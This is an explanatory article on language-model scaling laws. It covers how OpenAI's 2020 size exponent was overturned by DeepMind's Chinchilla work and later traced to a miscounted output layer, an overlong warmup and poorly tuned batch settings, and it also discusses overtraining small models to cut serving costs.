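# How rival labs and outside replicators corrected published AI scaling laws

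## How labs choose between a larger model and more training data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from its size, the amount of text it trains on, and the computing power used to train it. Researchers derive one by training many small models, measuring how well each performs, and fitting a curve to the results. Developers then extrapolate far beyond those results to plan training runs that can cost tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI published the first widely used scaling law for language models in 2020, DeepMind published a conflicting one in 2022, and people outside the two companies have since found mistakes in both.

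### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. **Loss** (L) is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right piece, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

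**Parameters** (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Labs differ on whether to count the tables that convert text into numbers and back. This choice matters little for a large model but a lot for a tiny one.

**Tokens** (D) are the pieces of text, often short words or parts of longer ones. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 4.57 bytes of English per token for Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer.

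**Compute** (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that training takes. It follows almost directly from the other two. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes four more, because the training procedure needs one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the signals passing between layers. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, gives the derivation. The result is

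C ≈ 6ND.

The approximation leaves out some computation, mainly in the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind compared the approximation with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the two agreed to within about 10%.

### Why a fixed budget forces a choice

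A lab usually knows its compute budget before training starts, since it has a certain number of chips for a certain number of weeks. It can usually do the largest run only once. With compute (C) fixed, the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) is fixed too, so a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens.

To see which split is best, one needs a formula for loss in terms of both. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed

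L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect predictor, because the next word in ordinary text can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the loss added because the model has only N parameters, which limits what it can capture even with perfect training. The third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The formula assumes that the model never repeats text during training, and the DeepMind experiments stayed below one full pass over the data.

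A, B, E, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to DeepMind's results and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, doubling the model's parameters shrinks the second term by about 21%, and doubling the training tokens shrinks the third by about 22%.

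Take a small budget of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs and split it in three ways:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Model-size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 million | 100 billion | 500 | 0.625 | 0.197 | 2.640 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 5 billion | 4 billion | 0.8 | 0.204 | 0.641 | 2.662 |

The small model has too few parameters to make full use of its training text, while the large one has too little text for its size. Differences of a tenth in loss matter because, by the same formula, a run that balanced model size and data well would reach the loss of either model with less than half the compute.

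### The compute-optimal split

The best split for any budget comes from a short piece of calculus. Replace D in the formula with C/(6N), so that loss depends on N alone, and set the derivative to zero. This gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

In words, at the best split a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Everything in the equation except N and D is constant, so N^α has to grow in proportion to D^β. Putting C/(6N) back in for D, N^(α+β) grows in proportion to C^β, and therefore

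N ∝ C^a with a = β/(α+β), and D ∝ C^b with b = α/(α+β).

The two exponents add up to 1, and the competing laws differ in the size exponent, a. If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute should go toward a model ten times larger trained on ten times more text, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. If a is higher, models should grow faster than their training data. A small β gives a small a, because loss then falls slowly as data grows, and more of the extra compute has to go to data for the data penalty to shrink as fast as the size penalty. The values from Besiroglu and colleagues give a = 0.51 and an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter.

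The figure of 20 tokens per parameter has become a rule of thumb, but it depends on the tokenizer and minimizes only the compute used in training. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models whose tokens ranged from 1 to 12 bytes, and found that the best ratio of bytes to parameters stayed nearly constant while the ratio of tokens to parameters did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models that will serve many users on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model takes less compute to run. The compute-optimal split matters most for the largest models. Czech, Xu and colleagues note in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) that developers still often train these models close to that split.

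### Three ways to estimate the exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated a by three routes.

In the *fixed-size method* (Approach 1 in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models"), DeepMind researchers trained models ranging from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest, and plotted each run's loss against the compute it had used so far. At each of 1,500 compute values, they noted the model size of the run with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law relating those sizes to compute, which gave an exponent of a = 0.50.

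The *IsoFLOP method* (Approach 2) is closer to the table above and requires only fitting parabolas and straight lines. The researchers fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and trained models of different sizes at each, stopping each run when it had used the budget. At each budget, the losses form a U-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and a parabola fitted to the points gives the size with the lowest loss. The researchers then plotted the nine best sizes against budget on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line, whose slope, a, was 0.49. Czech and colleagues describe this method as probably the most widely adopted of the three, and list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users.

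The *parametric method* (Approach 3) fits all five constants of the loss formula to all the runs at once, without searching for valleys. It then computes a from α and β, which gave 0.46 in the DeepMind paper. Because the method yields the whole loss surface, it can also estimate how much worse a lopsided split would be. But the fit requires a numerical search that can go wrong, and runs with varied ratios of tokens to parameters. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the two penalties shrink together and the fit cannot separate their effects. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that the constants then become practically impossible to determine, especially when α and β are close, as they usually are.

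### How a badly tuned small model distorts the fit

All three methods assume that each model performed about as well as it could for its size and data. Whether this is true depends on settings that N and D don't include.

At each training update, the model processes a batch of tokens, and the training procedure slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The *batch size* is the number of tokens per update, and the *learning rate* sets the size of the adjustment. The learning rate normally climbs from zero during a *warmup*, because large early steps can make training unstable, and falls during a *decay* towards the end of the run so that the model can settle.

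The best learning rate and batch size change with scale. DeepMind trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10^-5, and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, with a peak of 1 × 10^-4. In OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the critical batch size, beyond which adding tokens to each batch brings diminishing returns, roughly doubles for every 13% fall in loss. A batch size that suits a large model with low loss is therefore wasteful for a small model with higher loss.

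A model with 10 million parameters that trains on 200 million tokens, at about half a million tokens per batch, gets fewer than 400 updates. If researchers give every model the same warmup of 3,000 updates, this one stops before its learning rate reaches a seventh of the intended peak. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the best models at small compute budgets are then the ones that train long enough to get past the warmup. With compute fixed, those are the smaller models, so the fitted curve of optimal model size against compute starts too low and rises too steeply.

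The common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate over a number of training steps that the researcher must choose in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models performed noticeably worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. For the same reason, the loss measured partway through a long run is higher than the final loss of a run planned for that shorter length. Many developers now prefer a schedule that holds the learning rate constant after warmup and starts lowering it when they decide to end the run, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026).

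Good tuning takes many runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares scaling laws fitted after trying different numbers of settings combinations at each model size. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. The paper also found that small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, which is a problem because scaling laws are fitted to small models.

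Labs also have no agreed training recipe to copy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) estimated the best learning rate as a function of model size (N) and amount of training data (D) from its own training runs, and compared the result with the one explicit formula its developers could find in other developers' reports. Its value was about 60% higher, after a rough correction for the different schedules. The estimate also depended strongly on which text was used to measure loss.

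### Why extrapolation magnifies the error

Labs can use small training runs to predict the results of large ones because power laws have held over many powers of ten. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this range as the reason for the laws' influence. Extrapolating that far also turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the training plan.

A small error in the smallest training runs can greatly change the model size predicted for a large budget. Suppose the true optimum is 10 million parameters at 1.2 × 10^16 FLOPs and 1 billion at 1.2 × 10^20. Compute grows by a factor of 10,000 and model size by 100, so a = 0.5. If poor settings in the smallest runs make 5 million parameters look best there, the slope rises to 0.575. At 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the budget DeepMind reported for Gopher, the correct line gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per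 parameter. The incorrect line gives 131 billion parameters and 0.73 trillion tokens, or fewer than 6 tokens per parameter.

DeepMind's IsoFLOP and parametric methods differed by only 0.03 in the size exponent, but their estimates diverged as models grew. For a model of 400 million parameters, the IsoFLOP estimate was 7.7 billion training tokens and the parametric estimate was 9.2 billion. These were close enough for most purposes, so a reader who looked only at small models had little reason to suspect an error. For a model of 1 trillion parameters, the estimates were 26.5 trillion and 94.1 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the disagreement to a faulty fit.

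The power law may also be inexact. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimal model size grew somewhat more slowly at high compute budgets than the power law predicts, and warned that they might still be overestimating it. Settling this requires large runs, rather than more small ones, that use the same compute but divide it differently between model size and training data. DeepMind had only one such pair, Gopher and Chinchilla.

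## OpenAI's 2020 rule and DeepMind's 2022 refit

OpenAI published its scaling law in January 2020 and advised using most of any new compute to train a larger model. DeepMind repeated the analysis in March 2022 with bigger models and concluded that the training data should grow as fast as the model. For the largest compute budgets of the time, the two rules differed about sevenfold on the best model size. DeepMind trained a model to test its own rule.

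### The OpenAI experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those in the tables that convert text into numbers. They used WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It held 22.9 billion tokens, and they kept 660 million of these for testing.

Nearly every model was trained on the same schedule of 250,000 updates with 524,288 tokens in each. The learning rate rose for 3,000 updates and then fell along a cosine curve to zero at the end. A full run used 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through WebText2. The researchers estimated how well a model would do with less compute by taking its loss partway through the long run, instead of training it again on a shorter schedule. They then noted which model size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. DeepMind's later fixed-size method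 was similar but used four schedules for each size instead of one.

Porian and colleagues report that the raw results gave a size exponent of 0.88. With that exponent, ten times more compute would mean a model 7.6 times larger and only 1.3 times more text.

Kaplan and colleagues didn't recommend the raw figure, because they knew that one batch size could not suit every model. They estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch, using the formula

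C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit),

where B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size for the loss that the model had reached. At a loss of 4, their fit puts the critical batch size at about 270,000 tokens, so a run with the standard batch used almost three times the compute it needed. At a loss of 2.5, the critical batch size is about 2.5 million tokens and the excess is only about 20%. The correction therefore cut the compute assigned to small, high-loss models by much more than the compute assigned to large ones. That flattened the line of best size against compute, and the exponent fell to 0.73.

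This adjusted exponent became OpenAI's rule. With ten times as much compute, the rule calls for a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on about 1.9 times as much text. With a billion times as much compute, the model becomes almost four million times as large and the text increases about 270 times. The number of updates hardly changes, because nearly all the extra text goes into larger batches.

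OpenAI gave this advice because larger models in its runs reached any given loss after fewer tokens than smaller ones. "Big models may be more important than big data," Kaplan and colleagues wrote. Training a model until it stopped improving therefore looked wasteful. They estimated that researchers typically stopped when the loss was about 2% above its final level. Training a model 2.7 times larger and stopping at 10% above its final loss would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

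### Two passages that bore on the rule's reliability

DeepMind later disputed the OpenAI paper's claim about learning-rate schedules. Kaplan and colleagues tried a range of schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice hardly mattered, provided that the sum of the learning rates over the run was large enough and the schedule included a warmup and a final decay to nearly zero. The remaining differences looked like noise, since repeated runs varied by about 0.05 in loss.

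That test covered finished runs, whereas the compute comparison used losses from early in the long runs, when the learning rate had barely begun to fall. Kaplan and colleagues partly acknowledged this gap in a list of caveats, noting that a short run might do better with a higher learning rate and that they hadn't tried it.

The other passage describes a contradiction between two of their own laws. Loss falls with compute C as C^-0.050 under the first law, and with data D as D^-0.095 under the second, which applies when data is the bottleneck. Under the recommended split, data grows only as about C^0.27, so the loss of a model short of data could fall no faster than about C^-0.03. With enough compute, the first law would predict a lower loss than the second allowed.

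Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two curves crossed at around 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The most obvious interpretation, they wrote, was that the laws broke down at or before that point. They also suggested that the crossing might mark the stage at which a model had extracted all the reliable information in text. They kept the recommended split in the meantime, and described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away.

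It was closer than that in compute. DeepMind's Gopher, announced in December 2021, used about two thirds as much.

### DeepMind's refit

By early 2022, developers had built several models with well over 100 billion parameters: OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion), AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (178 billion), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion), and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion). All four were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so model size had tripled while the amount of training text stayed about the same. According to Porian and colleagues, OpenAI's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several of its successors. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues acknowledged that DeepMind had taken the same approach when they announced their new results in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022).

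Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and used larger models, because they thought OpenAI's choices on both had misled it. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

All three of their methods gave a size exponent far below OpenAI's. To see how much each estimate depended on particular runs, they refitted it 100 times on random samples containing 80% of the data:

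| Method | Size exponent | Middle 80% of refits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-size | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Parametric | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |
| OpenAI (2020) | 0.73 | not given |

The faulty fit makes the range for the parametric method implausibly narrow, but it doesn't affect the other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets, and got 0.50 for C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 for code from GitHub.

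The practical difference between 0.73 and 0.50 depends on the budget. OpenAI's rule in full is

N = 1.3 billion × (C_min / 8.64 × 10^19)^0.73,

and C_min is half of C for a run at the critical batch size. The next table compares it with DeepMind's fixed-size estimate. The last row is Gopher's budget.

| Compute (FLOPs) | OpenAI's best size | Tokens per parameter | DeepMind's best size | Tokens per parameter |
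| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 | 0.87 billion | 22 | 0.91 billion | 20 |
| 10^21 | 4.7 billion | 8 | 2.9 billion | 20 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 485 billion | 0.4 | 67 billion | 21 |

At 10^20 FLOPs, the OpenAI and DeepMind rules give nearly the same model size. Porian and colleagues, whose experiments roughly matched the scale of OpenAI's, stopped at about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. So OpenAI's rule gave sensible sizes near the top of the range in which OpenAI had data, but the sizes it gave for much larger models were all extrapolated.

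### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind made two direct comparisons. The smaller one, in an appendix, used 10^21 FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the best size under OpenAI's rule, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the best size under their own. Both had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

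The larger comparison used Gopher, which DeepMind had already trained. For Gopher's budget, the three methods put the best size between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had four times as many parameters and had been trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND approximation, the two training budgets were similar, at 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher.

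Chinchilla did better almost everywhere:

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, 64 examples given) | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 80.8% | 79.2% |
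| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 MMLU subjects, tied in two and lost in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench, it lost to Gopher on four of 62 tasks. It also scored 82.3% on RACE-h, compared with 47.9% for the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, but that gap is hard to interpret because the two teams worded their prompts differently.

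Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from changes other than the split between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with a newer optimizer, the procedure that turns derivatives into parameter adjustments, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. When they tested both setups on a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's clearly performed better. They also changed the tokenizer slightly and used a different mix of training text.

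These changes might matter quite a bit, because the split alone is expected to lower loss only slightly. The formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts a loss of about 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher. DeepMind had only the two large runs, so nobody can say how much of Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead on MMLU came from the optimizer. Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which raised the chance that its training data included some test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of raw text prediction than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

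The comparison at 10^21 FLOPs avoids these problems, but its compute budget is almost 600 times smaller. Each test compensates fairly well for the other's weaknesses.

### Why a trained model settled the question

More curves would probably not have revealed the error, because the wrong law fitted its data about as well as the corrected one did. Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's setup on two collections of text and got raw exponents of 0.84 and 0.86. The fitted lines explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size. After the researchers corrected the setup, the exponents fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and the lines explained 99.7% and 99.8% of the variation.

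In October 2020, Henighan and other OpenAI researchers extended the analysis beyond text and found laws roughly consistent with the 0.73 exponent. But Porian and colleagues point out that this study shared some of the original study's methodological problems.

Tests at small compute budgets can barely distinguish the two rules, because the rules recommend similar model sizes there and loss changes slowly around the best size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. At 10^21 FLOPs, the size OpenAI's rule recommended was only 1.6 times DeepMind's, so the two models were bound to reach similar losses. At Gopher's budget, it was about seven times DeepMind's.

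Each fitted law also depends on choices that critics can dispute, such as the learning-rate schedule, how to count parameters and which runs to leave out. Chinchilla's test scores don't depend on those choices. DeepMind also made its prediction before training Chinchilla, then tested it with as much compute as it had used for its largest model, knowing the prediction could fail publicly.

OpenAI's rule called for a larger model than Gopher, with about 485 billion parameters trained on about 200 billion tokens. If the rule had been right, performance at this budget should have improved as size rose from 70 billion parameters towards 485 billion. But Gopher did worse than the 70-billion-parameter model, despite being much larger.

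Chinchilla showed that Gopher was too large, which is strong evidence against an exponent of 0.73. But it couldn't distinguish 0.50 from 0.46, because DeepMind never trained the 40-billion-parameter model that the parametric method predicted would be best. It also didn't show that 20 tokens per parameter is exactly right, since a model trained on 15 or 30 would probably have beaten Gopher too.

### Confirmations, and a dispute about data quality

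According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Google replicated the main result in its 2023 technical report on the PaLM 2 model, finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, so this wasn't a fully independent check.

In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek used the IsoFLOP method on several collections of text, after tuning the batch size and learning rate for each level of compute. On their main collection, they got an exponent for model size close to DeepMind's. They also found that the best split between model size and data depends on the quality of the text, with better text calling for fewer tokens per parameter. On OpenWebText2, an imitation of OpenAI's collection that they considered higher in quality, the exponent was 0.578. With that value, a hundredfold increase in compute would roughly halve the best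 number of tokens per parameter.

Porian and colleagues doubt the explanation. They trained on OpenWebText2 and got an exponent of 0.518. OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens, and they suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs went through it more than once, which would make additional training look less useful than it would with fresh text. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating DeepSeek's runs with more text of the same quality. DeepMind's exponents of 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code suggest that the kind of text makes a modest difference.

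In 2024, Hu and colleagues, who developed the small MiniCPM models in China, used the parametric method and found that their models needed many more tokens per parameter than DeepMind's. They attributed the difference to improvements in model design since 2022. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements but got a result very close to DeepMind's law.

Meta's estimate for its Llama 3 models was also higher than 20. The forum post *on ai scaling* gives it as 37 tokens per parameter at 4 × 10^25 FLOPs, growing by half for every thousandfold increase in compute, which implies a size exponent of about 0.47. According to the post, the best ratio is three to six times higher for models that use only a small part of their parameters on each token, a design that many developers now favor.

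So the exponent has held up better than the ratio. Groups using different training text, model designs and software keep finding exponents near 0.5, and none has come near 0.73. The best ratio depends on more than the tokenizer, so each lab has to measure its own.

### Why many later models use far more than 20 tokens per parameter

Developers have since deliberately gone well past all of these ratios. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports in *Open-weight models* that training data per parameter in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. By August 2025, recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

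The next table lists some models from 2023 and 2024. The token counts come from *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), the online tutorial *Scaling laws*, and Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 12 trillion | 24,000 |
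| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 889 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Qwen2-72B | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |

The reason is the cost of serving. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a developer who expects to serve D_s tokens over the model's lifetime spends a total of

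6ND + 2ND_s.

The compute-optimal split ignores the second term. When D_s is large, it pays to make N smaller and train for longer.

According to the formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion parameters, would reach the same loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10^23 FLOPs. But it would use 70 billion fewer operations for every token served, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or a billion requests of 2,500 tokens each.

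Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) did this analysis properly in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, for both compute and real-world prices, and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than they would under DeepMind's rule. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* extends the argument to systems that try a problem many times, since a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute.

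Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a model smaller than the optimum is useful when the cost of running it counts, and Hoffmann and colleagues had listed cheaper serving among Chinchilla's advantages.

DeepMind's law concerns the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, so overtraining doesn't count against it. To refute the law, someone would have to hold training compute constant and get a lower loss at a ratio of training tokens to parameters far from the predicted one. Developers who overtrain accept a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved, and they can use the law to estimate roughly how much higher. The *Scaling laws* tutorial quotes Meta as saying that its flagship Llama 3 model was about the compute-optimal size and that it trained the smaller ones for much longer than was optimal.

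Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* separates two reasons that developers trained smaller models on more text. They moved from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's because they understood training better, and they overtrain models to reduce the cost of serving them.

Overtraining has limits. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 29 trillion tokens and about five times the training compute to match it. Even these estimates may be too low. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that quality kept improving throughout. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated how much the additional tokens would help at extreme ratios. Useful text is also limited, which *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* gives as a reason to look for ways to spend more compute on each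 training example instead.

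## Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Chinchilla's test scores showed that OpenAI's exponent was wrong, but not why. DeepMind blamed the learning-rate schedule. In June 2024, two independent groups tested that explanation, and both found that it accounted for little or none of the gap. The main causes were a layer that OpenAI had left out of its count and training settings that suited large models much better than small ones.

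### DeepMind's explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the losses OpenAI measured partway through its long training runs were too high, which made short runs look worse than they were.

Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training* that, at any given number of updates, the best result came from a cosine schedule of exactly that length.

But losses that are too high don't necessarily give the wrong exponent. The size exponent depends on which model has the lowest loss at each compute budget. If an unfinished schedule adds 0.05 to the loss of every model at some budget, the same model still has the lowest loss. To change the exponent, the schedule would have to raise the losses of large and small models by different amounts, and that difference would have to vary with the budget. Porian and colleagues point out that DeepMind showed that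 a mismatched schedule raises the loss but never showed that it changes the exponent.

The explanation spread anyway. The *Scaling laws* tutorial, for example, teaches that OpenAI's laws are flawed because every run used the same schedule.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's experiment

Porian and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, the University of Washington and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre set out to reproduce OpenAI's wrong answer and then remove its causes one by one. They built 16 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, using a modern design similar to Meta's Llama. At first they copied OpenAI's batch size, warmup, decay and way of counting parameters.

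They trained models on OpenWebText2, the imitation of OpenAI's collection, and on RefinedWeb, which holds about 600 billion tokens of general web text and is closer to the largest part of DeepMind's mix. They compared the models at 12 compute budgets, each double the last, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, and used a variant of the IsoFLOP method to estimate the best model size at each.

The project took more than 900 training runs and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, about half a percent of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla alone. The table gives the size exponent after each change. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row removes the decay.

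| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to run length | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

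The last column gives the range of the best ratio across budgets. The ratio varied almost two-hundredfold under OpenAI's setup but hardly varied in the last row, as an exponent of 0.5 implies.

### The uncounted output layer

A language model uses an input table to convert text into numbers and an output layer to convert numbers back into text. The input table requires almost no arithmetic because the model only looks up entries in it, but the model has to multiply by every number in the output layer to score all the tokens in its vocabulary.

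Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out of their parameter counts because this made their laws more consistent across models of different depths. Porian and colleagues suspect that the compute figures omitted the output layer's arithmetic because OpenAI used the same numbers for both tables.

OpenAI's method leaves out the output layer, which hardly matters for a large model but matters a lot for a small one. The smallest of the 16 models has 5.17 million parameters, not counting the input table, and 4.84 million of them are in the output layer. OpenAI's method counts only the other 0.33 million, so it leaves out 94% of the arithmetic. For the largest model, it leaves out about 8%.

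Small models therefore seemed to use much less compute than they did. At a given nominal budget, the smallest model could do almost 16 times as much arithmetic as the count included, while the largest could do only 1.09 times as much. At low budgets, the extra training made small models outperform somewhat larger ones that should have been the best choice. At high budgets, all the serious candidates were large enough for the error to be slight. So the line relating best size to compute was too low at small budgets and roughly right at large ones, which made it too steep. Counting the output layer cut the exponent on RefinedWeb from 0.835 to 0.706.

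### A warmup longer than the whole run

OpenAI's learning-rate warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, and many of the small models should have finished training before it ended. At low compute budgets, this favored models small enough to train past the warmup, which made the line relating the best model size to compute too steep.

Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters, so a model with 5 million parameters warmed up for 5 million tokens. With this change, the best run at each budget was at least five times as long as its warmup, and the exponent fell to 0.602.

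OpenAI's paper already contained evidence of this problem. One of its graphs shows the best number of updates at each compute budget, and for many budgets that number is near or below 3,000.

### The small effect of learning-rate decay

After fixing those two problems, Porian and colleagues tested the effect of learning-rate decay. They gave every combination of model and budget its own cosine schedule that ended when the budget ran out. This roughly doubled the compute the experiment needed, because they could no longer take the losses for several budgets from one long run.

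On RefinedWeb, the exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.59 to 0.62 and 0.56 to 0.59, barely touch, so the drop is probably real. On OpenWebText2, the intervals overlap widely. Either way, most of the gap to 0.50 remained.

The final experiment is stronger evidence against DeepMind's explanation. It held the learning rate constant after the warmup, with no decay, and still gave an exponent of 0.497. If matching the decay to the length of the run were essential, it should not have produced this result.

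The models that determined OpenAI's exponent also trained at an almost constant learning rate. In the reproduction, the best run at every compute budget used fewer than 10 billion tokens. On a cosine schedule that takes 131 billion tokens to reach zero, the learning rate falls by less than 1.5% over the first 10 billion.

Learning rate decay lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that it helps more as compute grows. A developer who skipped it would get a worse model, even though the best model size would be about the same.

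### Batch size and optimizer settings

With OpenAI's half-million-token batches, the smallest model in the reproduction would get only about 200 updates at 20 tokens per parameter.

Porian and colleagues searched for better batch sizes and learning rates on models with 5 million to 108 million parameters, then extrapolated to the larger ones. The smallest model did best with a learning rate more than four times the original and batches of about 41,000 tokens, which now gave it about 2,500 updates from the same text. The largest did best with batches of about 1.3 million tokens and a learning rate slightly lower than the original.

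Small batches worked badly at first because a third setting, β2, was too low. The optimizer, AdamW, scales each adjustment by a running average of recent squared derivatives, and β2 determines how far back that average reaches. Small batches give noisier derivatives, so they need a longer average. At the common β2 value of 0.95, the average covers roughly the last 20 updates. Raising β2 to 0.99 for the smaller models extended it to about 100 and made small batches work.

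These changes brought the exponent on RefinedWeb to 0.497. Extrapolating the line more than 20,000-fold to Chinchilla's compute budget gives a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The same settings also worked on OpenWebText2 without a new search, giving an exponent of 0.518.

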